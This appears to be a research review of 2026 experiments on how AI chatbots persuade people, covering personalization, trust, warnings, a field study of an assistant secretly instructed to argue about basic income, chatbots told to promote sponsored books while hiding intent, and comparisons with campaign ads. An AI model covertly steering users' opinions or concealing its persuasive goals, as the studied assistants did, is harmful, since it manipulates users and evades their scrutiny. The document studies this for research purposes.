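Two experiments from 2026 tested whether friendliness or personal references affect decisions, and their results conflicted. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 British participants considered a flood-protection project in an invented city. They read experts' recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks, then talked with an AI that argued the experts had exaggerated those risks. The AI made the same counterarguments to everyone. Some participants got a warm version that used greetings, praise and emojis. Some got explanations built around their job, studies or hobbies, and others got both or neither.

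The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. On a 0 to 100 scale, its effect was about 7 points larger than that of the version with only warmth or the version with only personal references. The version with both had an effect 3.6 points smaller than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. The personal references made answers longer without adding evidence, and the analogies may have distracted people from the arguments.

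Neither feature clearly changed trust. Participants rated the plain version's competence at 5.09 out of 7 and the others between 4.79 and 4.87, differences that could be due to chance. Reliance did not clearly change either: of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget, 54 to 60 percent rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. The study had no group without an AI, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

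People who rated the AI as more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it lost less. But they gave these ratings after making their decisions, so being persuaded may have affected their trust instead of the other way round.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay*, found that personalizing an AI's arguments changed people's decisions. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. In some conversations, the AI framed its case around the person's demographics and values without changing the evidence. This raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent and roughly doubled the odds of moving further toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's manner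 to the person's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

The two experiments may disagree because they involved different kinds of decisions. Someone's priorities and attitude to risk can reasonably affect which stock suits them, while a hobby has no bearing on the cost of a flood. Personal details can likewise be relevant or irrelevant to political questions. Whether a basic income would replace Social Security matters a great deal to Carol, but a love of gardening would be irrelevant.

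The stock experiment also suggests that personalization can work without increasing trust. Participants moved toward the AI's advice without rating the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or correct. An assistant with a good memory might therefore persuade Carol by choosing what to emphasize, even if its memory never made her trust it more.

### What suspicion does to persuasion

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether trust affects persuasion by changing how people saw an AI before it argued with them. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. A stronger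 version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger message, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 34.4 percent without a message and 22.1 percent with the stronger one. Participants who saw the stronger message kept paying attention, and they wrote more and argued back more.

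In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI that usually argued against their view on housing or another political issue. Some first saw a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning did not mention any party. Those who saw it changed their opinions about half as much as those who did not.

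The table shows how much each message reduced opinion change.

| What people read about the AI | Study | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| It may be biased, although its developers try to prevent this | DiGiuseppe and Robison | No clear reduction |
| Its training data favor the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% (9 to 35) |
| The same, with its chief executive's links to that party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% (16 to 40) |
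| It can be prompted to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46% (33 to 58) |

These percentages are less certain than the intervals suggest. Both studies measured change from before the conversation to after it, and neither had a group that received no persuasion. Some people who start with a strong view give a milder answer the second time, even without a conversation in between. If this shift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points in the study of economic beliefs, the stronger message would have reduced actual persuasion by 34 percent rather than 28 percent.

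The estimated size of the warnings' effect also depends on how the results are averaged. On a 0 to 100 scale, opinions changed by an average of 8.42 points without a warning, and warnings reduced that change by an average of 2.06 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter rather than half. The averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain. The warnings clearly helped, but "about half" is only a rough estimate of how much.

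Suspicion of an AI's motives seems to matter more than general distrust of AI. The warnings lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.83 points out of 100, a drop that could have been due to chance. A notice about accidental bias had little effect, perhaps because it described an unintended flaw rather than an attempt to influence the reader. Telling people which side the AI would argue for did not clearly add to the general warning's effect. AI conversations still changed minds when people thought they were talking to a human, both in the experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) and in the experiment on immigration policy by Chen and colleagues.

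### The missing experiment

The bias messages and warnings show that lowering trust can weaken persuasion, but not that raising trust above its usual level would strengthen it. Most participants probably had no strong reason to suspect the chatbot at the start, and chatbots persuaded them despite being unfamiliar. A year of good advice might make Carol more receptive to the assistant's arguments, or she might already be about as receptive as she will ever be.

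None of these studies tested the whole sequence from memory to trust to changed political opinion. Researchers could test it by giving people an assistant for several months, with memory for a random half, then measuring their trust and having both versions make the same case for a policy. A third group could talk with a new assistant that had a summary of each person's earlier conversations with another one. If the familiar assistant with memory persuaded people more than the new one with the same information, the relationship would explain the difference. If those two persuaded people equally well, and better than the assistant without memory, the information would explain their advantage.

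The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset could help answer part of this question. Each participant talked with one of four models about the same topic for four weeks, and the researchers measured persuasion after each session. But the topics were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation, so only one is close to an ordinary policy dispute. Velez and colleagues studied political persuasion after repeated use in a field experiment that gave people four weeks to get used to an assistant before it began making political arguments.

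## Eight weeks with an assistant that argued covertly

A company that wanted to sway users through an everyday assistant would have to wait for a suitable moment, because most people come for help with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an assistant to test how much it could persuade users under those conditions. They also gave some of the same users a single, openly persuasive conversation, so that they could compare the two kinds of persuasion in the same population and on the same questions.

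### A working assistant and three groups

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About one in 1,100 enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general. The assistant could search the web, generate images and speak. Users chose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and could upload a document that carried over their preferences and past conversations from other chatbots. Their ratings of the assistant improved over the roughly four weeks they had to get used to it.

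The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of a universal basic income.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.
- 1,106 people, the control group, used the ordinary assistant and then had a survey conversation about something unrelated.

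The covert assistant argued for a basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. Carol, the salon owner, opposes it. If she asked how to keep a stylist on through a slow month, the assistant would answer, explain what a basic income is, and add a sentence or two on how it might help. Its instructions allowed this at most once per conversation, and only where it fit naturally.

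The researchers chose basic income because it gave covert persuasion a good chance of working. It is not a prominent issue, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to many everyday subjects. Economic problems appeared in 1.8 percent of conversations and everyday money and work topics in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

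It was difficult to write an instruction that worked equally well for both sides. In tests of the first draft on real opening messages, the assistant brought up basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for it, but only 2 of 40 when arguing against it. The researchers used software to revise the wording, which narrowed the gap in test conversations, with rates of 30 percent for the favorable version and 23 percent for the unfavorable one. But in the first week of real use, 29 percent of people whose assistant favored basic income had encountered the topic, compared with 16 percent of those whose assistant opposed it.

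### A tenth of the effect

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations toward the assistant's side, while the single overt conversation moved it 0.36. On the question about a payment of $1,500 a month, support moved 1 percentage point with covert argument and 21 with the overt conversation. The percentage-point results are less reliable because the researchers had not decided in advance how to turn the five-point answers into yes or no.

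The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the researchers' planned test, which was only for movement in the intended direction (p = 0.025), but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.00 to 0.07. The top of that interval is only a fifth of the overt effect, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two effects.

The models were also capable of persuading people. In a separate test with 1,000 people on Prolific, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Chen and colleagues also found Claude models the most persuasive of the seven they compared in 2026. Both Prolific results are well above the 0.36 among voters. The voters had answered a question about basic income week after week, which may have settled their opinions, and the two samples could differ in many other ways. Still, the gap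 suggests that even the overt effect depends on who is being persuaded.

### How rarely the arguments arrived

On average, users had about 18 conversations in which basic income could plausibly have come up, according to a classifier. The covert assistant raised it in 11 percent of those, or about two per person. These were 3.4 percent of all the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the topic.

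Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Only 44 percent of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, who were slightly more active users, being in the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points. Dividing by this figure gives the effect on the people the arguments reached:

*effect among those exposed = effect on the whole group ÷ increase in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

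The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only among people who had such a conversation. If hedged mentions also changed some people's opinions, 0.07 is a little too high.

The rarity of the covert arguments explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. If it explained the whole gap, the people exposed would have moved by 0.36 standard deviations, as in the overt conversation, and the covert group as a whole by 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. The group moved by less than a fifth of that. The remaining factor of about five arises because the covert arguments had a much smaller effect on the people who received them. This factor is uncertain, since the interval for the effect among those exposed runs from 0.00 to 0.14, but it is probably at least 2.5.

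### Why the arguments did little when they arrived

Covert arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt one. These counts probably understate the difference, because a conversation about basic income can argue for several sentences without naming it. Based on the averages, people who received covert arguments had about 2.7 such conversations each, so over eight weeks they read roughly 150 words in sentences that named the policy, fewer than the overt group read in one sitting.

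The covert arguments also appeared in conversations about other topics. Carol would be thinking about her stylist's wages, and could take the advice and ignore the argument for basic income. In the overt conversation, she would have to reply about basic income. The experiment did not vary length and focus separately, so it cannot show which mattered more.

Part of the gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, but a covert argument could be weeks old by the time of the survey. Among the 24 percent of respondents who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations for the whole group and 0.14 for those exposed. Widening the window to seven days reduced these figures to 0.06 and 0.09. This pattern is consistent with an effect that fades quickly,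 but people selected themselves into these groups by what they talked about, and the researchers had not planned the analysis.

The overt effect would presumably have faded too, but nobody knows by how much. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, and canceled it because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect had shrunk at the rate Chen and colleagues found for their conversations about college tuition, it would have been about 0.14 standard deviations after five weeks. That is still twice the covert effect among those exposed, though no longer five times.

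The researchers also report that more exposure did not produce a larger effect. Comparing users by how many arguments they received could mislead, because people who talk more about money may differ in other ways. The researchers instead replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment under the hidden instruction and counted the predicted openings, meaning the times it would have led to an argument about basic income. The third of users with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. Yet the covert effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. The estimated change was −0.003 standard deviations of opinion for each standard deviation of predicted openings (−0.045 to 0.038).

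This result makes it unlikely that a few more mentions would have had a dramatic effect, but it cannot rule out that each one helped a little. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the effect would have been about 0.02 in the bottom third and 0.05 in the top third, or an increase of roughly 0.015 for each standard deviation of predicted openings. That increase lies well within the interval.

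### Hiding the purpose and slipping in the topic

The assistant concealed its purpose and brought its argument into conversations about other things. Other experiments suggest that, of these two tactics, only bringing the argument into unrelated conversations makes persuasion much weaker.

One of them took place on the same platform in July 2026, before the basic income experiment. The researchers gave users a task about social media and, for a random half of the 4,423 people enrolled, secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media benefits mental health. The rest got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, although the persuasion was equally secret in both experiments. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks. The set topic is the most obvious reason for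 the larger effect, but social media may also be an easier subject, and the researchers had not registered this pilot in advance.

Concealing a chatbot's purpose can make it more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. All of them heard that the conversation was campaign outreach, and the chatbot had the same instructions for everyone. The researchers varied only what people learned about the chatbot beforehand.

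| What people saw | Change in agreement, 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

Telling people about the assistant's goal halved the change in their opinions. The notice also quoted the instruction to hide that goal, and this instruction may have annoyed people more than the goal itself. The researchers had picked issues on which people were relatively easy to persuade, so the size of the reduction may differ on other issues.

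The label alone made no difference, probably because 98 or 99 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking with an AI. A typical chatbot app doesn't hide this, but some covert persuaders do. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the tactics of undisclosed AI accounts in a discontinued experiment on Reddit.

However, a persuader that has to hold back to keep its purpose secret will be less persuasive. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2 percent did. When the chatbot was also told to be subtle and hide its intent, the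 figure fell to 40.7 percent, which erased about half its advantage over the search page. People also became worse at identifying the promoted books, with their average accuracy score falling from 17.9 to 9.5 percent. Choosing a book is much easier than changing a political opinion, but a political persuader would face the same trade-off between persuasion and secrecy.

In earlier experiments that found clear effects from a concealed slant, the researchers also chose the topic. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, and a writing assistant that favored one answer shifted what they later said they believed. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed assigned political topics with models whose partisan slant was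 not disclosed, and about 80 percent began by asking what the topic was. Democrats moved toward the model's slant whether it was liberal or conservative, while Republicans who used a conservative model showed no clear change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports large shifts among people who didn't know a chatbot was trying to influence their moral judgments, and the shifts had grown two weeks later. The researchers chose the subjects of these conversations too, and with only 53 participants, the estimates are very uncertain.

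The table puts the results from the assistant side by side, in standard deviations.

| Persuasion | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Covert, basic income, whole group | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Covert, basic income, people exposed | 0.07 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Covert, basic income, people exposed who had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.24) |
| Hidden purpose, set topic (social media) | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) |
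| One overt conversation, basic income | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |

### What users noticed

Users could sense that something was different without discovering the hidden instruction. The covert group agreed more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (by 0.11 each). All four differences were between 0.12 and 0.15 points on the five-point scales.

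These reactions are small and only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The covert group still sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the assistant about as much. But the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers would not have.

Still, arguing covertly was a poor trade-off, because it reduced persuasion roughly as much as it reduced suspicion. People rated the overt chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than the control conversation on trying to persuade them. The covert assistant had about a tenth of the overt chatbot's effect on opinion and aroused about a twelfth as much suspicion.

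A company could have the assistant argue more forcefully, but users might like it less. Velez and colleagues took 437 user messages for which the covert assistant had mentioned basic income in its reply, and generated new replies under the overt instruction. They scored both versions with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher overall, and 0.76 higher where the overt reply also raised basic income. No users rated these replies, so the scores are only a rough guide to how users would react.

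Public accusations of bias could further harm a company that did this. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people who read that ChatGPT favored the other party were harder to persuade, and their willingness to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions fell by 0.20 standard deviations. Outsiders could find grounds for such accusations without seeing the company's instructions, by regularly sending its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers had become more political.

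### Did trust make people easier to persuade?

The experiment is a small test of whether people are more open to an assistant they trust. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant before the arguments began, and 0.021 among those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The p-value implies that the true effect among people who trusted the assistant could be anywhere from about 0.05 standard deviations smaller to 0.13 larger than among those who did not.

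Even among users who trusted the assistant, the estimated effect was only a sixth of the effect of overt persuasion. People came to the experiment with different levels of trust, so those who trusted the assistant may have been easier to persuade for other reasons. Four weeks is also a short time for people to get to know an assistant.

### Could a determined company do better?

The experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and paid people to keep talking. Exposure grew slowly until midway through the eight weeks, when they added a daily lead story and suggested conversation topics, chosen to create openings for basic income. Every group got these features, so the comparison remained fair. On abortion or a presidential candidate, a covert assistant would probably have fewer openings and face firmer opinions.

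Other design choices also limited how persuasive the assistant could be. It could argue only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. It followed a written instruction and had none of the persuasion training that made some models in the UK experiments more effective. The researchers also did not test an assistant that drew on biased sources. A company could instead push its users gently to the left or right on every issue, which would give it many more chances to persuade them but would also leave more evidence for auditors to find.

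Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. Orchinik and Rand found that a more pointed warning, shown just before a conversation, reduced opinion change considerably, so the consent form may have made the covert persuasion less effective. But it cannot easily explain the difference in effect between covert and overt persuasion, because people in all three groups had read it.

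The experiment did not test personalization. The covert assistant used each person's earlier answers to decide which side to argue, and fitted its remarks to what the person was discussing. But it had no instruction to find out why someone supported or opposed a basic income, and users in every group could import their preferences from other chatbots. To test whether personal data makes covert persuasion stronger, researchers would have to give the assistant the hidden instruction in two groups and let it use personal data in only one.

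## What explains the difference between ads and conversations

The UK chatbots moved agreement with a policy by 9.4 points on average, about twelve times the 0.8 points by which an average advertisement moved candidate preference in the 2020 presidential race. Most of this gap disappears when researchers test advertisements and chatbots on the same issue, so personalization has less to explain than people often assume.

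### What else differs

Presidential advertisements are about candidates voters have heard about for months or years, and party labels decide most people's choice. A chatbot that argues for building homes on low-quality green belt land raises a question many participants may never have considered. The conversation is also longer, at nine minutes compared with about 30 seconds for an advertisement. In the advertising experiments, some viewers already firmly supported the candidate whose advertisements they watched, so their views could shift little further in that candidate's favor. In several chatbot experiments, including those by Argyle's team, the AI argued against whatever each person already believed, so almost everyone could shift toward the AI's position.

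On a policy question, a video can do about as well as a chatbot. In their first 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a three-minute video of a teacher who had seen excellent undocumented students unable to afford college. It moved opinion by 0.349 points on a five-point scale, or nearly 9 percent of the scale's length. That is close to the UK chatbots' average, even though the video used no AI or personal data and viewers couldn't reply. The researchers chose the video because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study, so most videos would probably do worse.

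How much chatbots persuade people also depends on the topic. In the American experiments by Lin and colleagues, each chatbot moved candidate preference by about 1.4 points, but one arguing for legalizing psychedelics raised support by 14.8 points among strong opponents.

### Advertisements and chatbots in the same experiment

The teacher's video was a benchmark for a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which moved opinion by 0.363 points. The difference between their effects could easily be due to chance. Five weeks later, 57 percent of the chatbot's effect and 56 percent of the video's remained.

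Chen and colleagues then ran a harder test for the advertisements. They had 5,267 people either watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, talk with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or see something irrelevant. The issues were college tuition for undocumented immigrants, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot won over almost exactly the same share of people, but the advertisements did 0.06 points better on the five-point scale (p = 0.018).

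Chen and colleagues also simulated what each method would cost in a real campaign, including the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. Since the chatbots were no more persuasive than traditional methods once people were talking to them, their advantage presumably came from cheaper exposure. The researchers add that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand.

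By August 2025, chatbots had become the more persuasive option. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues tested four newer models on two of the same issues. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the persuader's side.

| Issue | Advertisement | Chatbots | Chatbots' effect as a multiple of the advertisement's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition for undocumented immigrants | 13.5 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
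| Minimum wage | 5.9 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

The immigration result is more reliable than the minimum wage result because the researchers randomly assigned people to the advertisement or a chatbot. The minimum wage advertisement failed to play and left a blank page, so they took its effect from their 2025 study. That effect was originally 9.7 points, but it fell to 5.9 when they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones. This is a big adjustment for two samples that differed only slightly on the characteristics measured. With the original figure, the chatbots' effect would be 1.4 times the advertisement's.

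Each comparison also used only one advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of advertisements' effects was about half their average. If that also holds for policy advertisements, and the immigration one was average, an advertisement one standard deviation better would have had an effect of about 20 points, matching the chatbots. A campaign that tested its advertisements might find one that good.

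Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' progress to more capable models, which may be right, but they also changed the instructions. In 2025 they drew on training materials for canvassers and told the chatbot to build rapport, show vulnerability and acknowledge emotions. In 2026 they either simply asked it to persuade or told it to use information. The chatbot's side of a typical conversation grew from under 300 words to 614. Rapport-based instructions had made the UK chatbots less persuasive, so dropping those instructions may explain part of the improvement.

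If getting someone to talk costs the same as before, a 50% larger effect would lower the estimated cost per persuaded voter to about $32 to $49. This assumes voters would be as willing to have the longer conversations as the short ones.

### What the pooled studies add

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* offers little evidence on whether conversations persuade better than static messages, because it compares AI with human persuaders. In most of the studies it counts as interactive, the human also had a conversation. If conversation made both equally more persuasive, the gap between them would stay the same and the analysis would show no benefit from interactivity. The exceptions are the two 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the "human" was a video and the chatbot was not clearly more persuasive.

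The meta-analysis has one large estimate in favor of interactivity, adjusted for the model and the subject, but it depends on very few studies. All comparisons using Claude were interactive, and all using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 were static. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, with two interactive comparisons from the debates by Salvi and colleagues and two static ones from a study of health stories. The adjusted estimate therefore rests largely on the contrast between political debates and health stories.

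The AI Trials Observatory (Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, 2026) is a regularly updated review of randomized trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The reductions of 1.15 and 0.79 in the original conspiracy experiments were therefore unusually large. Because the average covers whole conversations, it does not show how much of the effect came from the back-and-forth and how much from the evidence the AI supplied.

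### The explanations side by side

The table lists the most informative test of each proposed explanation. The effect sizes cannot be added together because some tests changed several things at once.

| Explanation | Best test | Estimated size | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile personalization | UK experiments, with and without personal data | 0.43 points, about 5% more persuasion | Strong for the data tested. Browsing records and long-term memory remain untested |
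| Answering stated reasons | Lin and colleagues in Poland, with a chatbot told to ignore them | 1.6 of 9.9 points (−2.9 to 6.0) | Weak, because the interval is very wide |
| Interactivity | Costello and colleagues, conversation against one tailored message | 21% of the effect (−1% to 42%) | Moderate. The beliefs were conspiracy theories, and the conversation also allowed more text |
| Volume of information | AI slowed to human speed and length | 4.2 points, about 30% of the effect | Strong for speed and length together, weaker for the number of facts |
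| Trust and rapport | Orchinik and Rand, with and without a warning | A quarter to a half less opinion change | Good evidence that suspicion hurts. No test of whether long-term trust helps |
| Guaranteed attention | Velez and colleagues, overt against covert persuasion | 0.36 against 0.03 standard deviations | Strong for the total gap, but length, focus and timing also differed |
| Choice of issue | Videos about policies against advertisements for candidates | About 9 points against 1 or 2 | Probably the largest factor, but the figures come from separate studies |
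| Measurement straight after treatment | Chen and colleagues, after five weeks | 57% of the chatbot's effect left, 56% of the video's | Fairly strong. Both faded at a similar rate |

Persuasion looks stronger in a survey than in ordinary life when participants have to pay attention and answer questions immediately afterward. Participants in the advertising surveys had to do both too, so these conditions explain the difference between surveys and real campaigns much better than the difference between advertisements and chatbots within surveys.

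The estimates of how much interactivity adds are fairly similar. Conversation accounted for about a third of the effect in the UK experiments. In the conspiracy experiment, a single tailored message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect (58 to 101 percent). Neither comparison separates the effect of the back-and-forth from that of the extra text.

Comparing the slowed AI with the unrestricted AI separates length from the number of turns. In a second version of the paper on champion debaters, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the unrestricted AI, so the number of turns cannot explain the unrestricted AI's advantage.

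More text does not always help. Costello and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive, which cut its words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 and its factual claims from 26 to 18. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points with the short replies and 10.9 with the usual ones. The difference could be chance, but the interval makes it unlikely that short replies weakened the effect by more than 1.5 points. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may need only one good explanation of why it did. Additional arguments may be more persuasive when the subject is a policy such as a basic income, which has many advantages and drawbacks.

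The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues are also evidence against a simple rule that more facts persuade more. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to use information cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers then had a model rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link with opinion change. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their state representative, had the strongest link. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has already started to agree, so these ratings are weak evidence about cause and effect.

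Some evidence or reasoning does seem necessary for persuasion, at least on conspiracy theories and candidates. When Costello and colleagues forbade the chatbot to use either, belief in conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points. The researchers assigned that instruction at random, so the result does not depend on counting facts. It also fits newer evidence that chatbots can persuade people with mostly true information. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold that the UK researchers used, and the chatbot still moved agreement by more than 12 points.

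Trust in AI may make people easier to persuade, but it doesn't seem to be required. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 2.1-point larger effect on conspiracy beliefs. People with fairly low trust, one standard deviation below average, still moved by 10.7 points. The experiments didn't randomly assign levels of trust, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people could explain the pattern.

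### Do participants say what researchers want to hear?

A skeptic could doubt that the conversations changed opinions at all. When researchers ask the same question again after the chat, participants can easily guess which answer the researchers want, and might give it to be polite. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It could also inflate the chatbots' lead over advertisements if people feel more obliged to agree with a chatbot that has just replied to them than with a video.

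The usual reply is that the effects last, and few people would remember months later which answer would please the researchers. Costello and colleagues found almost no fading after two months, and a small part of the AI's effect in the contest with expert persuaders remained after about ten months.

This reply works for the part of the effect that lasted. The part that disappeared could have been politeness, or real persuasion that people forgot, and a follow-up survey cannot distinguish them. Some people may also repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, although that becomes unlikely after ten months.

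Comparisons between chatbots help limit how much of the remaining effect could be politeness. In the UK experiments, the smallest open model moved agreement by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7, though participants answered the same questions and could guess the purpose equally well with either. If politeness added the same amount to every result, it could add no more than about 1.2 points. The Polish chatbots without facts give a similar limit of 2.2 points out of 9.9. These limits would be too low if people humored impressive chatbots more than feeble ones, but even then the quality of the arguments would make a difference.

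Researchers can also tell participants what the chatbot is trying to do. If participants wanted to please, telling them should increase the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that it halved the effect, and Costello and colleagues found no clear change (9.1 points with the disclosure, 10.9 without). Some participants may have resisted because they resented being persuaded, which could hide a smaller wish to please in others. Still, neither result suggests that a wish to please produced most of the opinion change.

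Costello and colleagues also tested whether people were only admitting that their particular evidence was wrong while still believing the theory. Some participants rated a statement of the theory that left out that evidence, and their belief fell by 13.3 points, no less than usual.

Actions are harder to fake than answers, but a participant could still sign a real petition, as many did in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), or donate part of a bonus, because the study seemed to expect it. The donation experiment is more convincing because professional canvassers asked for the same donation in the same setting and raised much less than the AI did.

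### Which explanations survive

The choice of issue explains most of the twelvefold gap between ads and conversations. Ads about policies can move opinion far more than ads for presidential candidates, and chatbots are also much less persuasive about those candidates than about policies. On the same policy, older chatbots were no more persuasive than an ad, while newer ones were about one and a half to two times as persuasive.

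The best-supported explanation for this smaller lead is that a chatbot can present a lot of relevant information quickly. A one-minute ad fits perhaps 150 spoken words, about a quarter of what the newer chatbots wrote. But the older chatbots also wrote more than a short ad could fit, and it gave them no advantage, so the quality and relevance of the information must matter as well as its quantity.

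Profile personalization is not the main explanation. It made the UK chatbots more persuasive, but they would keep about 95 percent of their effect without it. Rapport is not a good explanation either, since chatbots that focused on listening and shared values were less persuasive than chatbots given no advice on how to persuade. Neither result rules out an advantage for an assistant that someone has used and trusted for years.

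Nobody has separated the effect of interactivity from that of the extra text that comes with it, or measured precisely how much it helps to answer a person's own reasons. One experiment could do both, using a single policy and a single model. Researchers would randomly assign people to a general 700-word article, an article of the same length that answers reasons they had written down, a conversation in which the chatbot also writes 700 words, or the campaign's best advertisement. Comparing the two articles would show how much answering stated reasons adds, and comparing the tailored article with the conversation would show how much the back-and-forth adds. For Carol, whose worry about Social Security few others may share, the tailored article might persuade her nearly as much as the conversation would.

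## How much AI persuasion reaches voters, and what to expect

Most experiments measured how a conversation affects the person who has it. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such conversations, and the US midterms of November 2026 gave the first real indication of how many do.

### Text conversations in the midterms

Campaigns used AI mostly internally. The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step* reports a survey in which 87 percent of campaign strategists said they used it daily. Far fewer campaigns used it to talk with voters, and those that did mainly used text messages.

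NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News, campaigns give the model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, and the model records what voters care about. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, recommends a one-sentence opening, an introduction and a question. It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number.

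Republicans adopted the technology faster, but Democrats used it too. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Nobody has a reliable count of such campaigns, partly because, as vendors told NPR, their clients would rather not talk about it.

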